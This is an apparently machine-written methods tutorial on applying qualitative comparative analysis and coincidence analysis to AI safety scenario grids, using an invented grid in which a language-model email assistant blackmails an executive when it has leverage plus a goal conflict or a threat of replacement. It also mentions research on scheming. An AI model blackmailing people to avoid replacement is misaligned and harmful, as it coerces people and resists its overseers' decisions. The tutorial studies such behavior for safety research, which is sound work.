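# Qualitative comparative analysis and coincidence analysis for finding conjunctive causes of AI misbehavior

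## Scenario grids and causes that work only in combination

Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) and coincidence analysis (CNA) are methods for finding which combinations of conditions are enough to produce an outcome, and whether more than one combination can do so. QCA comes from the social sciences, where researchers use it to compare countries, firms or policies. CNA grew out of the philosophy of causation. AI safety researchers can apply both methods to data they now collect on how often a language model misbehaves as they switch features of a test scenario on and off.

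Suppose a company uses a language model as an email assistant, and in a test the model blackmails an executive to stop a decision. Several features of the scenario might have contributed: the model has a goal that conflicts with the company's plan, the company has told the model it will be replaced, and the inbox holds compromising information about the executive. Rerunning the scenario with one feature removed at a time works well enough for finding the cause if each feature's contribution to the risk doesn't depend on the others. But if some features only work together, the effect of removing one depends on which others are still present, and this method can be badly misleading.

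Statisticians know this problem from agriculture and industry. *Multi-Factor Experiments*, a set of lecture notes on experimental design, gives the example of a farmer who chooses a fertilizer first and then compares varieties of corn. The farmer never finds out whether one variety responds more strongly to fertilizer than another. Box (1989), in *Do Interactions Matter?*, makes the same complaint about engineers who change one factor at a time, a method that "does not take care of interactions", which are cases where the effect of one factor depends on another. A factorial experiment solves this problem by varying the factors together and testing their combinations.

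AI safety researchers have begun to vary the factors in test scenarios independently. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) criticizes earlier tests of scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, for leaving the contributing factors "tightly entangled" within each scenario. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) varied 12 factors independently over 628,653 samples, but its statistical model has a separate term for each factor and none for combinations.

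### An invented grid

A scenario grid is a set of versions of one test scenario that differ in which of several features are present. Each of these features is a factor, and each combination of factor values is a cell. A run is one sampled response or trajectory of the model in a cell. Language models usually answer the same prompt differently across runs, so each cell needs many runs. The cell's outcome rate is the share of its runs that show the misbehavior.

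The grid below has three factors. G stands for a conflict between the model's goal and the company's plan, T for the threat of replacement, and L for the compromising information, or leverage. Each factor is either present or absent, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells, with 100 runs in each. The figures are invented and are cleaner than real ones would be.

| Cell (G, T, L) | Goal conflict | Threat of replacement | Leverage | Blackmail rate |
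|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | no | no | no | .00 |
| 100 | yes | no | no | .01 |
| 010 | no | yes | no | .02 |
| 110 | yes | yes | no | .03 |
| 001 | no | no | yes | .04 |
| 101 | yes | no | yes | .70 |
| 011 | no | yes | yes | .75 |
| 111 | yes | yes | yes | .92 |

The model blackmails when it has leverage plus either motive. Leverage without a motive has very little effect, and the same is true of both motives without leverage.

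Changing one feature at a time would mislead an investigator here, because blackmail is common only when leverage is combined with at least one of the two motives. In the full scenario, cell 111, the rate is .92. It falls to .75 without the goal conflict, .70 without the threat and .03 without the leverage, which suggests that leverage is the cause and the motives matter little. Yet leverage alone leads to blackmail in only 4 runs of 100. Adding one feature at a time to the bare scenario, cell 000, gives rates of .01, .02 and .04, which suggests that none of the three features matters much.

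(With three factors, the two rounds of testing happen to cover all eight cells between them, so an investigator who did both would have the whole grid and could simply look at it. With ten factors they would cover 22 cells out of 1,024.)

The effect of goal conflict in this grid depends on leverage and threat. Adding goal conflict raises the blackmail rate by one percentage point wherever leverage is missing, by 66 points where there is leverage but no threat, and by 17 points where there are both. The last increase is small because leverage and threat already produce blackmail in 75 percent of runs without goal conflict. The rate of .92 with all three present is about what we would expect if goal conflict and threat each triggered blackmail independently. If goal conflict does so with probability .70 and the threat with probability .75, both fail with probability .30 × .25 = .075, and the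 model blackmails in the remaining 92.5 percent of runs.

### Sufficient, necessary and minimal

A condition is sufficient for an outcome if the outcome occurs whenever the condition does, and necessary if the outcome occurs only when the condition does. Rubinson and Ragin (2025), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis for Qualitative Field Research*, describe both as subset relations. Cases with a sufficient condition are a subset of cases with the outcome, and cases with the outcome are a subset of cases with a necessary condition. In their example, HIV infection is necessary for AIDS because people with AIDS are a subset of people with HIV. Blocking a necessary condition prevents the outcome by every route. In the invented grid, leverage is close to necessary for blackmail. Removing the goal conflict from the full scenario still leaves a blackmail rate of .75, but removing leverage by keeping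 compromising information from the model lowers the rate to .03.

A conjunctive cause is a set of factors that produce an outcome only together. Goal conflict and leverage form one, and threat and leverage form another. These two combinations lead to the same outcome, which is called equifinality. A grid could have conjunctive causes without equifinality, if it has a single conjunctive cause, or equifinality without conjunctive causes, if several factors each produce the outcome alone.

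Both methods write such findings in Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false. A capital letter means that a factor is present and a small letter that it is absent. The sign * means "and", and + means "or", in the inclusive sense that allows both. Cell 101 is therefore G\*t\*L, and the whole reading of the grid shrinks to the formula

G\*L + T\*L

which is the same as L\*(G + T). Blackmail is also frequent under G\*T\*L, of course, but that combination has a factor too many, because either motive can go and the rest still suffices. A combination is minimally sufficient when it is sufficient and stops being so as soon as any one of its parts goes. Getting from a table of cells to a formula that contains only minimal combinations is the job of Boolean minimization in QCA and of a related procedure in CNA.

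### Mackie's house fire

None of G, T and L is sufficient for blackmail on its own, and only L is close to necessary, but it still seems right to call all three causes. In *Causes and Conditions*, the philosopher J. L. Mackie (1965) explains what such a claim could mean by imagining a house fire that experts trace to an electrical short-circuit. The experts know that the short-circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could have started one. They also know it was not sufficient, since nothing would have burned without inflammable material nearby, or with a good sprinkler in the right place. They mean that the short-circuit, the inflammable material and the missing sprinkler were together sufficient, and that the others would not have been enough without the short-circuit.

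Mackie calls the short-circuit an INUS condition, an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. (The N originally stood for "necessary", but Mackie's commentary makes clear that he meant non-redundant.) Formally, A is an INUS condition of an outcome P if, for some X and some Y, A\*X + Y is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor X is sufficient alone. In the grid, A is goal conflict (G), X is L and Y is T\*L. Neither G nor L is sufficient alone, but G\*L is, and T\*L is the other sufficient combination. Goal conflict is therefore an INUS condition if we read the high rates as "yes" and the low ones as "no".

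Two of Mackie's clarifications apply to the grid. First, a non-redundant part of a sufficient combination may still be replaceable. Leverage (L) produces the outcome only in combination with another factor, but that factor can be T instead of G, just as the oil stove could have replaced the short-circuit. Second, an INUS condition can appear in every sufficient combination, as L does, which makes it necessary for the outcome as well.

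The theory also explains why removing features one at a time from the full scenario gave such a lopsided result. On Mackie's account of single events, a factor is the cause only if no sufficient combination lacking that factor was present. In a cell 111 run where the model did blackmail, the goal conflict doesn't count as the cause because T\*L was also present. The threat is ruled out for the same reason, but leverage counts because it belongs to both combinations. Mackie's example is a cricket wicket-keeper, also a good batsman, who is injured during a match. His team loses his batting, and his substitute drops a vital catch. Either was enough to lose the match, but the injury caused both, so it counts as the cause of the defeat. Removing features one at a time therefore correctly identifies what was indispensable on one occasion, but the other cells are needed to learn when the model will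 blackmail in general.

Any such answer holds against a background, which Mackie calls the causal field. "What causes influenza?" has one answer for people in general and another for people among whom the virus is already present. A scenario grid fixes its field by giving every cell the same model, company and email tool. The model could not send a blackmail email without the tool, but because every cell has it, the tool cannot appear as a factor in any formula derived from the grid. For the same reason, G\*L + T\*L would be a finding about one model in one scenario. A different model might need a further factor or might not blackmail at all.

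One well-known objection to Mackie has much less force in a grid than elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) gives the case of factory hooters in Manchester, whose sounding regularly precedes the moment when workers in London go home. With suitable background conditions filled in, the Manchester hooters come out as an INUS condition of the Londoners' leaving, although both simply follow from its being five o'clock. Observed regularities can always mislead in this way, and Rubinson and Ragin accordingly describe QCA as a descriptive technique that cannot establish causation by itself. In a scenario grid, however, the experimenter decides which versions contain the threat of replacement. Nothing hidden can produce both the threat and the blackmail. (The wording of the threat may bring in something else, such as a hint that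 the whole scenario is a test, and no method of analysis can repair that.)

### Two methods and two questions

Charles Ragin introduced QCA in his 1987 book *The Comparative Method* for studies with too many cases to know each one well and too few for most statistical methods. It is meant to find the alternative combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. *Inferring Causal Complexity* (Baumgartner 2009) introduced CNA, which uses the same kind of data and builds on the tradition of Mackie's theory. CNA is also meant to uncover causal chains and structures with several effects, without the analyst having to specify beforehand which factor is the effect.

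Whether QCA or coincidence analysis helps find the causes of AI misbehavior depends on two questions. The first is whether they suit scenario grids better than regression does. Regression fits a numerical weight to each factor, and in principle it can also detect conjunctive causes if the analyst includes combinations of factors. The methods also have different purposes. Rubinson and Ragin say that QCA is the wrong technique for anyone who wants the net effect of each individual factor, which a safety researcher might reasonably want as well as the combinations.

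The other question is how these methods handle an outcome that is a rate rather than a yes or no. Mackie's definitions concern conditions that always bring about their effect. Baumgartner (2008), in *Uncovering deterministic causal structures*, likewise presents CNA as a procedure for deterministic structures, and notes that data may not show deterministic dependencies when a study does not control every relevant factor. By that standard, nothing in the invented grid is sufficient for blackmail, since the model does not blackmail in 63 of the 300 runs with leverage and at least one motive. Nor is leverage strictly necessary, because the model blackmails in 6 of the 400 runs where it has none. Applying either method in its basic yes-or-no form requires choosing how high a rate must be before a cell counts as a case of blackmail. That is easy in the invented grid because no cell has a rate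 between .04 and .70, but a real grid may not have such a gap.

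## How qualitative comparative analysis reduces a truth table

An analyst using QCA starts with an outcome and some factors that might explain it. They decide what counts as having each factor, group the cases by their combination of factors, code every combination 1 or 0 for the outcome, and remove the factors that make no difference. The result is a formula, with a few numbers that describe how well it fits. A case is a country, a firm or a person in most QCA studies, but in the invented grid it is a run, so there are 800 cases in eight combinations.

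Each added factor doubles the number of combinations. Most applications use three to eight factors, according to Ragin's *User's Guide to Fuzzy-Set / Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (2017). The cases must also differ in the outcome. If every combination leads to it, *Avoiding Common Errors in QCA* (Rubinson, Gerrits and colleagues, 2024) recommends reconsidering the definitions, for instance by changing "moderate" civic engagement to "strong." A safety researcher whose model pressures the executive under every combination could likewise narrow the outcome to explicit blackmail.

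### Calibration

Calibration means setting the rule for how far a case belongs to a set, such as the set of democracies or the set of runs with a threat of replacement. In a crisp set, a case's membership is either 1 (in) or 0 (out). Most factors in a scenario grid are crisp, because the experimenter either puts the feature into the scenario or leaves it out.

The experimenter still has to decide what "absent" means. Rubinson and colleagues warn that the negation of "rich" is "not rich", which includes many people who aren't poor. In the grid, a lowercase g could mean a model with no goal of its own or one whose goal fits the company's plan. The two may well have different blackmail rates, so the experimenter should pick one or give each its own value.

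Multi-value sets allow a condition to take more than two values. *Analysis of sufficiency*, a chapter of a QCA textbook, uses data on which democracies survived the period between the world wars. With economic development coded as high or low, 8 of the 10 highly developed countries stayed democratic. With three levels, all 5 countries at the top level stayed democratic, as did 3 of the 5 at the middle level. The rule that top-level countries stay democratic therefore has no exceptions in these data, but it accounts for only 5 of the 8 surviving democracies.

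Fuzzy sets allow any score from 0 to 1. In the usual "direct method" of calibration, the analyst chooses which values of a measurement score .95 (the threshold for full membership), .5 (the cross-over point) and .05 (the threshold for full exclusion). Ragin (2024), in *QCA Research Notes*, calibrates "avoiding poverty" this way for American survey respondents. A household income of three times the official poverty level scores .95, twice the level scores .5, and an income at the level scores .05.

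The scores in between lie on an S-shaped curve because the method works with the log odds of membership, ln(m / (1 − m)), where m is the membership score. The log odds are 2.94 at a score of .95 and 0 at a score of .5. A household at 2.5 times the poverty level is halfway between the incomes that receive those scores, so its log odds are 1.47 and its score is about .81.

Fuzzy sets also need their own versions of "and", "or" and "not". A case's membership in A\*B ("A and B") is the lower of its two scores, its membership in A + B ("A or B") is the higher, and its membership in a ("not A") is 1 minus its membership in A. A country that scores .34 as poor and .91 as democratic therefore scores .34 as "poor and democratic" and .91 as "poor or democratic". These scores measure how fully a case belongs to a set, not how often something happens, so a blackmail rate of .70 does not automatically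 translate into a membership score of .70.

### Coding the truth table

The truth table has one row for each combination of factors. With crisp sets, a row's consistency is the share of its cases that show the outcome, which in a scenario grid is just the cell's outcome rate. With fuzzy sets a case belongs partly to several rows, but it scores above .5 in only one of them, and the analyst counts it there. (A case with a score of exactly .5 on some factor has no such row, which is why QCA users avoid that score.)

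The analyst then sets two thresholds. The frequency threshold removes rows with too few cases, since a handful of cases can agree by luck. Ragin's *Set Relations in Social Research* compares a row where 3 out of 3 cases show the outcome with one where 17 out of 20 do. If the true rate were .65, 3 out of 3 would still happen 27 percent of the time, while 17 or more out of 20 would happen only about 4 percent of the time. The second row is better evidence despite its lower consistency. Rows below the threshold are treated as missing cells. QCA has three standard ways of handling missing cells, which produce complex, parsimonious and intermediate solutions. The invented grid has 100 runs in every cell, so all three would give the same formula.

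The consistency threshold, which in a scenario grid is the cut-off, decides which of the remaining rows get a 1. Rubinson and Ragin ask for at least .80 when the cases are aggregates such as countries, and at least .75 when they are individual people, who vary more. Ragin's guide also suggests looking for a gap in the scores. In the invented grid, a cut-off of .5 falls inside the wide gap, so cells 101, 011 and 111 get a 1 and the other five get a 0. That cut-off is much lower than QCA users normally accept. With a cut-off of .8, only cell 111 would get a 1.

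### Minimizing the grid by hand

Written out in full, the three cells coded 1 are

G\*t\*L + g\*T\*L + G\*T\*L

QCA shortens such expressions with a single rule. If two combinations lead to the same outcome and differ in only one factor, that factor makes no difference in that context, so QCA drops it. Ragin compares this to an experiment that changes one thing and holds the rest constant, and in a scenario grid, the comparison is such an experiment. For example, G\*t\*L + G\*T\*L equals G\*L\*(t + T), which reduces to G\*L because the threat is always either absent or present.

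The Quine-McCluskey algorithm applies the rule to every pair of cells coded 1:

- 101 and 111 differ only in the threat, so they merge to G\*L.
- 011 and 111 differ only in the goal conflict, so they merge to T\*L.
- 101 and 011 differ in both motives, so they don't merge.

The algorithm can use cell 111 in two mergers because repeating a combination changes nothing in Boolean algebra. It then tries to merge the shorter expressions, and continues until no more can be merged. Here it stops after one round, because reducing G\*L and T\*L to L alone would also require a 1 in cell 001, whose blackmail rate is only .04.

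Expressions that can't get any shorter are prime implicants. The last step is to check whether the formula needs all of them, using a chart that shows which cells each one covers.

| Prime implicant | 101 | 011 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G\*L | x | | x |
| T\*L | | x | x |

Only G\*L covers cell 101 and only T\*L covers cell 011, so both stay, and the formula is G\*L + T\*L.

In other tables the chart does remove a prime implicant. Ragin gives an invented example about strikes, where the factors are a booming market for the product (M), a threat of sympathy strikes (S) and a large strike fund (F). Strikes succeed in four of the eight combinations, and these merge into three prime implicants: M\*F, M\*S and S\*f. M\*F already covers one of the two combinations that M\*S covers, and S\*f covers the other, so the final formula is M\*F + S\*f. M\*S is still sufficient for success in this table,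 and Ragin's procedure drops it only because it is redundant. Sometimes several selections of prime implicants work equally well, and the software then prompts the user to choose between them based on their knowledge of the subject.

### Consistency and coverage

The truth table treats a rate of .70 and a rate of .92 as the same thing, so the analyst has to go back to the original cases to see how well the formula fits them. Consistency measures how close a combination comes to being sufficient, and coverage measures how much of the outcome it accounts for. Ragin defines them as

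consistency = Σ min(Xᵢ, Yᵢ) / Σ Xᵢ

coverage = Σ min(Xᵢ, Yᵢ) / Σ Yᵢ

where Xᵢ is the membership of case i in the combination and Yᵢ is its membership in the outcome. With crisp sets these sums are simple counts. Consistency is the share of cases with the combination that show the outcome, and coverage is the share of cases with the outcome that have the combination.

The model blackmails in 247 of the 800 runs. G\*L holds in the 200 runs from cells 101 and 111, and the model blackmails in 70 + 92 = 162 of them. The consistency of G\*L is therefore 162/200 = .81, and its coverage is 162/247 = .66.

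| Expression | Runs | Runs with blackmail | Consistency | Raw coverage | Unique coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G\*L | 200 | 162 | .81 | .66 | .28 |
| T\*L | 200 | 167 | .835 | .68 | .30 |
| G\*L + T\*L | 300 | 237 | .79 | .96 | |

The whole formula is less consistent than either of its parts because both parts include cell 111, which has the highest rate, but the whole formula counts that cell only once.

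Raw coverage is a combination's full share of the outcome, including cases that another combination also covers. Unique coverage excludes those shared cases. The unique coverage of G\*L is the 70 cases of blackmail in cell 101 divided by 247, or .28. The 92 cases in cell 111 belong to both combinations and make up the remaining .37 of the formula's coverage.

When unique coverage is very low, Rubinson and colleagues suspect that the analyst really has one combination with interchangeable parts. The figures here aren't especially low, but the same idea applies because G\*L + T\*L equals L\*(G + T). In such cases, Legewie (2013), in *An Introduction to Applied Data Analysis with Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA)*, suggests looking for a more general concept that covers both alternatives. Here that could be "a motive to stop the decision", which an experimenter could test by giving the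 model a third motive.

Coverage means something different in an experiment than in most QCA studies. Ragin treats it as a measure of empirical importance. In one of his invented examples, 96 percent of highly educated people avoid poverty, and they make up a third of everyone who does. When he changes the numbers so that they make up only 3 percent, with almost the same consistency, high education is no longer an important way to avoid poverty. In a scenario grid, however, the experimenter decides how common each combination is. If cell 101 had 1,000 runs instead of 100, with the same blackmail rate, the coverage of G\*L would rise from .66 to .90 and its consistency would fall from .81 to .72, but we would have learned nothing new about the model. We therefore can't use coverage in a grid with equal cells to infer which route to blackmail would be more common in actual use.

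With crisp coding, a run either contains blackmail or doesn't, so a combination's consistency with blackmail and its consistency with the absence of blackmail add up to 1. With fuzzy scores, the two can add up to more than 1, so a combination can look sufficient for both. *Analysis of sufficiency* gives an example of five cases with condition scores from .2 to .6 and outcome scores that are each .1 higher. The condition has a consistency of 1.0 with the outcome and .81 with its negation. Proportional reduction in inconsistency (PRI) corrects this by subtracting Σ min(Xᵢ, Yᵢ, 1 − Yᵢ) from the top and bottom of the consistency formula. In the example, PRI is 1 for the outcome and 0 for its negation.

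The tests for necessity use the same two fractions with their names swapped. Consistency is now the share of blackmail runs that have the condition. For leverage it is 241/247 = .98, well above the .9 that Rubinson and Ragin require. Coverage shows whether the condition is trivially common. In Ragin's example, almost everyone addicted to heroin once drank milk, but hardly any milk drinkers become addicted. Leverage has a coverage of 241/400 = .60, which passes Legewie's minimum of .5. Having at least one motive, G + T, also has a consistency of .98, but its coverage is only .405 because a motive without leverage rarely leads to blackmail. It would therefore fail Legewie's test, even though the model almost never blackmails without a motive.

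### Explaining the absence of blackmail

QCA users analyze the absence of an outcome separately from its presence. They describe causation as asymmetric, meaning that the explanation for why something doesn't happen need not be the reverse of the explanation for why it does. This is partly a matter of logic. If G\*L is sufficient for blackmail, removing G\*L doesn't necessarily prevent blackmail, because T\*L may still produce it. Rubinson and Ragin also make the empirical claim that the processes that prevent an outcome are usually distinct from the ones that produce it.

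Their example uses interviews with 39 women whom the United States had sent back to Mexico after they crossed the border without authorization. All four combinations that explain an intention to cross again include strong ties to the United States. One of the three combinations for women without that intention doesn't involve those ties. It describes women who had economic resources at home and whose last journey was long and included an encounter with bandits. This suggests an asymmetry, but the analysis has six factors and so 64 possible combinations. With only 39 women, at least 25 of those combinations have no cases, which could account for some of the asymmetry.

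In a complete grid with a single cut-off, the separate analysis can't find anything new. The five cells coded 0 in the invented grid reduce to

l + g\*t

so the model refrains from blackmail when it has no leverage or no motive. We get the same result by negating L\*(G + T) with De Morgan's law, which swaps "and" with "or" and present with absent. Ragin's guide confirms that the two routes can differ when the analyst uses missing cells to simplify the formula. They can also differ when each analysis has its own strict threshold. If a cell needs a rate of .8 to count as blackmail and a rate of .8 to count as its absence, cells 101 and 011 count as neither.

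The separate analysis is still worth doing because the two formulas can differ greatly in consistency. The formula for blackmail has a consistency of .79. The formula for its absence holds in 500 runs, and the model refrains from blackmail in 490 of them, for a consistency of .98. A safety researcher could therefore say with some confidence that withholding leverage prevents blackmail in this scenario, but not that leverage and a motive guarantee it.

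### Going back to the cases

In QCA, a row whose cases have different outcomes is called a contradiction. Rubinson and Ragin offer three possible explanations: the cases vary at random, the analyst has misclassified some of them, or the analysis lacks a factor that would separate them. To find out which, the researcher goes back to the cases, revises the factors or their calibration, and builds the table again. Ragin regards this movement between ideas and evidence as part of the method. In the border study, Rubinson and Ragin first used four factors and found one combination, with a consistency of .99 but a coverage of only .27. After adding two factors about the difficulty of the journey, they found four combinations with a combined coverage of .55.

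Legewie gives an example of a single round. Suppose high expectations from parents usually lead to high expectations in their children, with a few exceptions. The researcher might look closely at the exceptions, find that those children don't trust their parents, and add trust to the analysis.

The closest equivalent in AI safety is reading transcripts from runs that contradict the formula. The invented grid has 73 such runs. In 63, the model had leverage and a motive but didn't blackmail anyone, and in 10 it blackmailed without that combination. Some may be classification errors, such as a veiled threat that an automated grader missed. Others may show that a factor doesn't mean what the experimenter intended. For example, if in most of the 63 runs the model never opened the email with the compromising information, L should stand for leverage the model knows about, not just leverage in the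 inbox.

Two countries in the same row differ in many ways that the analyst hasn't coded, and any of these might be the missing factor that explains why only one had a revolution. But runs in the same cell start from the same scenario, so no further feature of the scenario can explain why they came out differently. They differ in what the model happened to do along the way, including whether it opened the email. Sorting the existing runs by these actions would be risky, because a model already inclined to blackmail may be more likely to look for material.

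Unlike most QCA users, the experimenter can turn the suspected difference into a factor and test it in new runs. One version of the scenario could put the compromising email directly in front of the model, and another could leave it in the inbox. New runs also guard against overfitting, since a researcher who keeps revising the factors until the contradictions disappear may end up with a formula that fits only the transcripts they have read.

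## How coincidence analysis builds a causal formula

Coincidence analysis (CNA) produces the same formula as QCA for the invented grid, G\*L + T\*L. QCA starts with whole cells and shortens them, whereas CNA starts with single factors and combines them only as far as necessary. CNA works this way because it is based on a theory of causation, developed from Mackie's, in which a formula can represent causes only if nothing in it is superfluous.

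### Removing idle parts

Most sufficient conditions aren't causes. If a goal conflict and leverage are sufficient for blackmail, then a goal conflict, leverage and a blue company logo are sufficient too, since adding something to a sufficient combination can't make it insufficient. Requiring minimal sufficiency removes irrelevant parts like the logo. But as Mackie realized, some minimally sufficient conditions still aren't causes, such as the Manchester factory hooters that sound just before London workers stop work.

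Suppose the Londoners leave work when it is five o'clock (F) or when their power fails (P), and the Manchester hooters sound (H) when it is five o'clock or when someone is testing them (X). If the hooters sound and nobody is testing them, it must be five o'clock, so the Londoners leave, which makes H\*x sufficient for their leaving. It is minimally sufficient because neither H nor x is sufficient alone. The hooters could sound because of a test, and there could be no test at any time of day.

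Baumgartner and Ambühl, in *cna*, the guide to the software for CNA, credit Graßhoff and May (2001) with the solution, which is to remove idle parts from necessary conditions as well. F + P + H\*x is necessary for the Londoners' leaving, because they never leave without at least one of the three. But F + P is already necessary without H\*x, since it is always five o'clock when H\*x holds. We can't remove F instead, because someone might test the hooters at exactly five o'clock, and then the Londoners would leave although H\*x is false. What remains is

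F + P ↔ the Londoners leave

where ↔ means "if and only if".

A list of alternatives is minimally necessary when it is necessary and stops being so as soon as any one of them goes. A MINUS formula combines the two requirements: every alternative on the left of the arrow is minimally sufficient for the outcome, and the whole list is minimally necessary for it. (MINUS doesn't stand for anything. De Souter and Baumgartner, in *New sufficiency and necessity measures for model building with Coincidence Analysis*, explain that the name just places the theory in the tradition of Mackie's INUS conditions.)

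### Difference-making pairs

Removing idle parts is a logical operation, but it corresponds to comparing pairs of cases in an experiment. In a difference-making pair for a factor, the factor and the outcome are both present in one case and both absent in the other. Both cases contain the rest of the factor's combination, and neither contains an alternative combination. Baumgartner and Falk prove in *Boolean Difference-Making* that a true formula has no idle parts if and only if each occurrence of each factor in it has such a pair.

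If we again read the high rates in the invented grid as "yes" and the low ones as "no", G\*L + T\*L passes this test.

| Factor | Combination | Cells compared | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | G\*L | 001 and 101 | .04 and .70 |
| L | G\*L | 100 and 101 | .01 and .70 |
| T | T\*L | 001 and 011 | .04 and .75 |
| L | T\*L | 010 and 011 | .02 and .75 |

Cells 011 and 111 also differ only in the goal conflict, but they don't form a difference-making pair for it, because T\*L is present in both.

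One pair is enough, so a factor can be a cause even if it makes no difference on average. Baumgartner and Ambühl's guide illustrates this with a psychological theory of "flow", the experience of complete involvement in an activity. In this theory, people experience flow when their skills and the challenge are both high or both low, so the formula is S\*C + s\*c ↔ F. If all four combinations of skill and challenge are equally common, half of the highly skilled people and half of the less skilled people experience flow. Skill alone therefore doesn't help predict flow, but once we know the challenge, skill determines whether a person experiences it.

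A factor can also look indispensable only because the analyst has left out another one. Suppose every threat of replacement in the blackmail scenario came with a deadline that afternoon. If the experimenter later varied the deadline separately, they might find that the deadline leads to blackmail even without the threat, and that the threat has no effect without the deadline. The MINUS theory therefore counts a factor as a cause only if it stays in the formula however many suitable factors we add. Nobody can test that completely, so researchers have to rely on assumptions about how the data came about.

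### Determinism and a homogeneous background

Since CNA assumes that causation is deterministic, any exceptions in the data must come from something the researcher didn't control.

CNA also assumes a homogeneous background, meaning that other causes of the outcome stay the same in all cases unless they work through the factors in the analysis. Baumgartner and Ambühl claim in *Causal Modeling with Multi-Value and Fuzzy-Set Coincidence Analysis* that if this assumption holds, at least one of the formulas that CNA returns is true of the structure behind the data. If it doesn't hold, researchers can still draw causal conclusions, but without that guarantee.

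A scenario grid keeps the causal field fixed, so the background is close to homogeneous when we compare cells, but not when we compare runs within a cell. In cell 101, the model blackmails in 70 runs and not in the other 30. If causation is deterministic, something must have differed between those two groups of runs, even if only the random draws that select the model's words.

The theory also makes it much harder to show that a factor is irrelevant than that it is relevant. A single difference-making pair establishes relevance, but establishing irrelevance requires showing that no such pair exists in any context. If an experimenter adds a deadline to the grid and it doesn't appear in the formula, it might still matter for another company or model, or even in the same grid. If G\*L led to blackmail in 84 percent of runs with a deadline and 78 percent without one, a consistency threshold of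 .75 would leave the deadline out, because G\*L meets the threshold without it. Safety researchers therefore shouldn't treat factors missing from a formula as harmless.

### The search in two phases

Formulas are hard to find by brute force because there are so many. With n factors that are each present or absent, there are 2^(2^n) ways to assign a yes or no to every cell, which comes to 256 for three factors and about 4.3 billion for five. CNA reduces the search by testing short expressions first and never extending one that has already passed.

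In its first phase, coincidence analysis looks for minimally sufficient combinations. We give it the 800 runs of the invented grid, name blackmail as the outcome, and set the consistency threshold to .75.

| Combination | Runs | Runs with blackmail | Consistency | Passes .75? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 400 | 166 | .415 | no |
| T | 400 | 172 | .43 | no |
| L | 400 | 241 | .6025 | no |
| G\*T | 200 | 95 | .475 | no |
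| G\*L | 200 | 162 | .81 | yes |
| T\*L | 200 | 167 | .835 | yes |

CNA also tests the absence of each factor, and pairs such as g\*L, but none of these has a consistency above .40. It then tests combinations of three factors, skipping those that contain G\*L or T\*L (cells 101, 011 and 111). The other five cells have rates of at most .04, so the first phase ends with G\*L and T\*L.

CNA never tests G\*T\*L, even though the model blackmails most often in that cell. G\*L already passes without the threat, so adding the threat would imply that it is needed there.

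In the second phase, CNA joins the surviving combinations with "or" until they cover enough of the outcome. With a coverage threshold of .75 as well, neither survivor is enough alone, at .66 and .68. Together they reach .96, with a consistency of .79, so both values pass. The result is

G\*L + T\*L ↔ blackmail

Strictly speaking, the double arrow is false, because 73 runs contradict the formula. By choosing thresholds below 1, the analyst accepts the formula as what the data would have shown without noise. (Consistency and coverage can mislead when an outcome is very common or very rare, and De Souter and Baumgartner have proposed adjusted versions.)

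The thresholds matter more in CNA than in QCA. QCA applies its consistency threshold to the rows of the truth table and usually has no coverage threshold, so the final formula can fall below the standard the analyst set. CNA applies both thresholds to the final formula and returns nothing if no formula passes. With a consistency threshold of .8 and a coverage threshold of .75, it would return nothing for the invented grid. G\*L and T\*L would each count as sufficient, but their combined consistency of .79 would fall just below .8.

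### Building up and reducing down

Building a formula up and reducing one down give the same result when the data have no exceptions and no missing cells, but they can give different results when there are exceptions. Baumgartner and Ambühl construct a set of 27 cases with three factors, A, B and C, in which the consistency of A\*B\*C is .75. Dropping C lowers it to .73, so with a threshold of .75, a method that removes one factor at a time keeps C and stops. But dropping B as well raises the consistency back to .75, so A alone would have been enough.

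QCA returns A\*b\*c + A\*B\*C for these data, and CNA returns A. Baumgartner and Ambühl prefer CNA's formula because it makes fewer causal claims and accounts for every case of the outcome, while QCA's accounts for only two thirds. With so few cases this seems right, since a gap between .73 and .75 could easily be chance. But the outcome is absent in the one case with A and C but not B. If we multiplied every case count by 100, as in a large scenario grid, CNA would still return A, even though there would be 100 such runs with no misbehavior.

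This happens because CNA pools all the runs that share a combination, whereas QCA codes each cell separately. In the invented grid, too, QCA with a cut-off of .75 would code cells 011 and 111 as 1 and cell 101, whose rate is .70, as 0. Its formula would then be T\*L, which misses the goal conflict. CNA finds G\*L at the same threshold because it averages cell 101 with cell 111, where the rate is .92.

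Pooling helps here, but it can also hide a low rate in one cell by averaging it with a high rate in another. If the rate in cell 101 were only .58, G\*L would still have a consistency of .75 and would stay in the formula. The result would suggest that the model usually blackmails when it has a goal conflict and leverage, but without the threat it would do so in little more than half of the runs. A researcher who reports a CNA formula for a scenario grid should therefore also report the rate in each cell the formula covers.

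### When several formulas fit

Sometimes the data fit more than one formula equally well. Consider a different invented model that has leverage in every cell. It blackmails if it has exactly one motive, perhaps because two at once look like a test. It also blackmails if it has both motives and a deadline (D). Two formulas describe this behavior:

G\*t + g\*T + G\*D

G\*t + g\*T + T\*D

The first two combinations cover every cell with exactly one motive. That leaves the cell with both motives and a deadline, which either G\*D or T\*D will cover. More runs wouldn't help choose between the two resulting formulas, because the formulas agree on all eight cells.

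CNA reports both formulas, and Baumgartner and Ambühl read such a list as "at least one of these is true". In both formulas, the deadline matters in combination with one of the motives, and only which motive is unsettled. Adding another factor can sometimes decide between the formulas, as Baumgartner and Falk show for a similar case, if the two give different results when that factor changes.

With few cases and many factors, the list of formulas that fit the data can become too long to be useful. For one of the published data sets included with the CNA software, the program finds 416 formulas under its standard limits on length, and 2,860 if the analyst allows combinations of four factors instead of three. In their guide, Baumgartner and Ambühl treat a result this ambiguous as no better than finding nothing. They ask researchers to always report how many formulas fit, so that readers don't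 mistake one of many candidates for the only one.

However, two different formulas can be compatible. If we lower the coverage threshold for the invented grid to .65 and keep the consistency threshold at .75, G\*L and T\*L each pass alone. CNA then returns them as two separate formulas instead of joining them. Both are submodels of G\*L + T\*L, which means that every causal claim in either one is also in the longer formula, so they describe the same structure in less detail.

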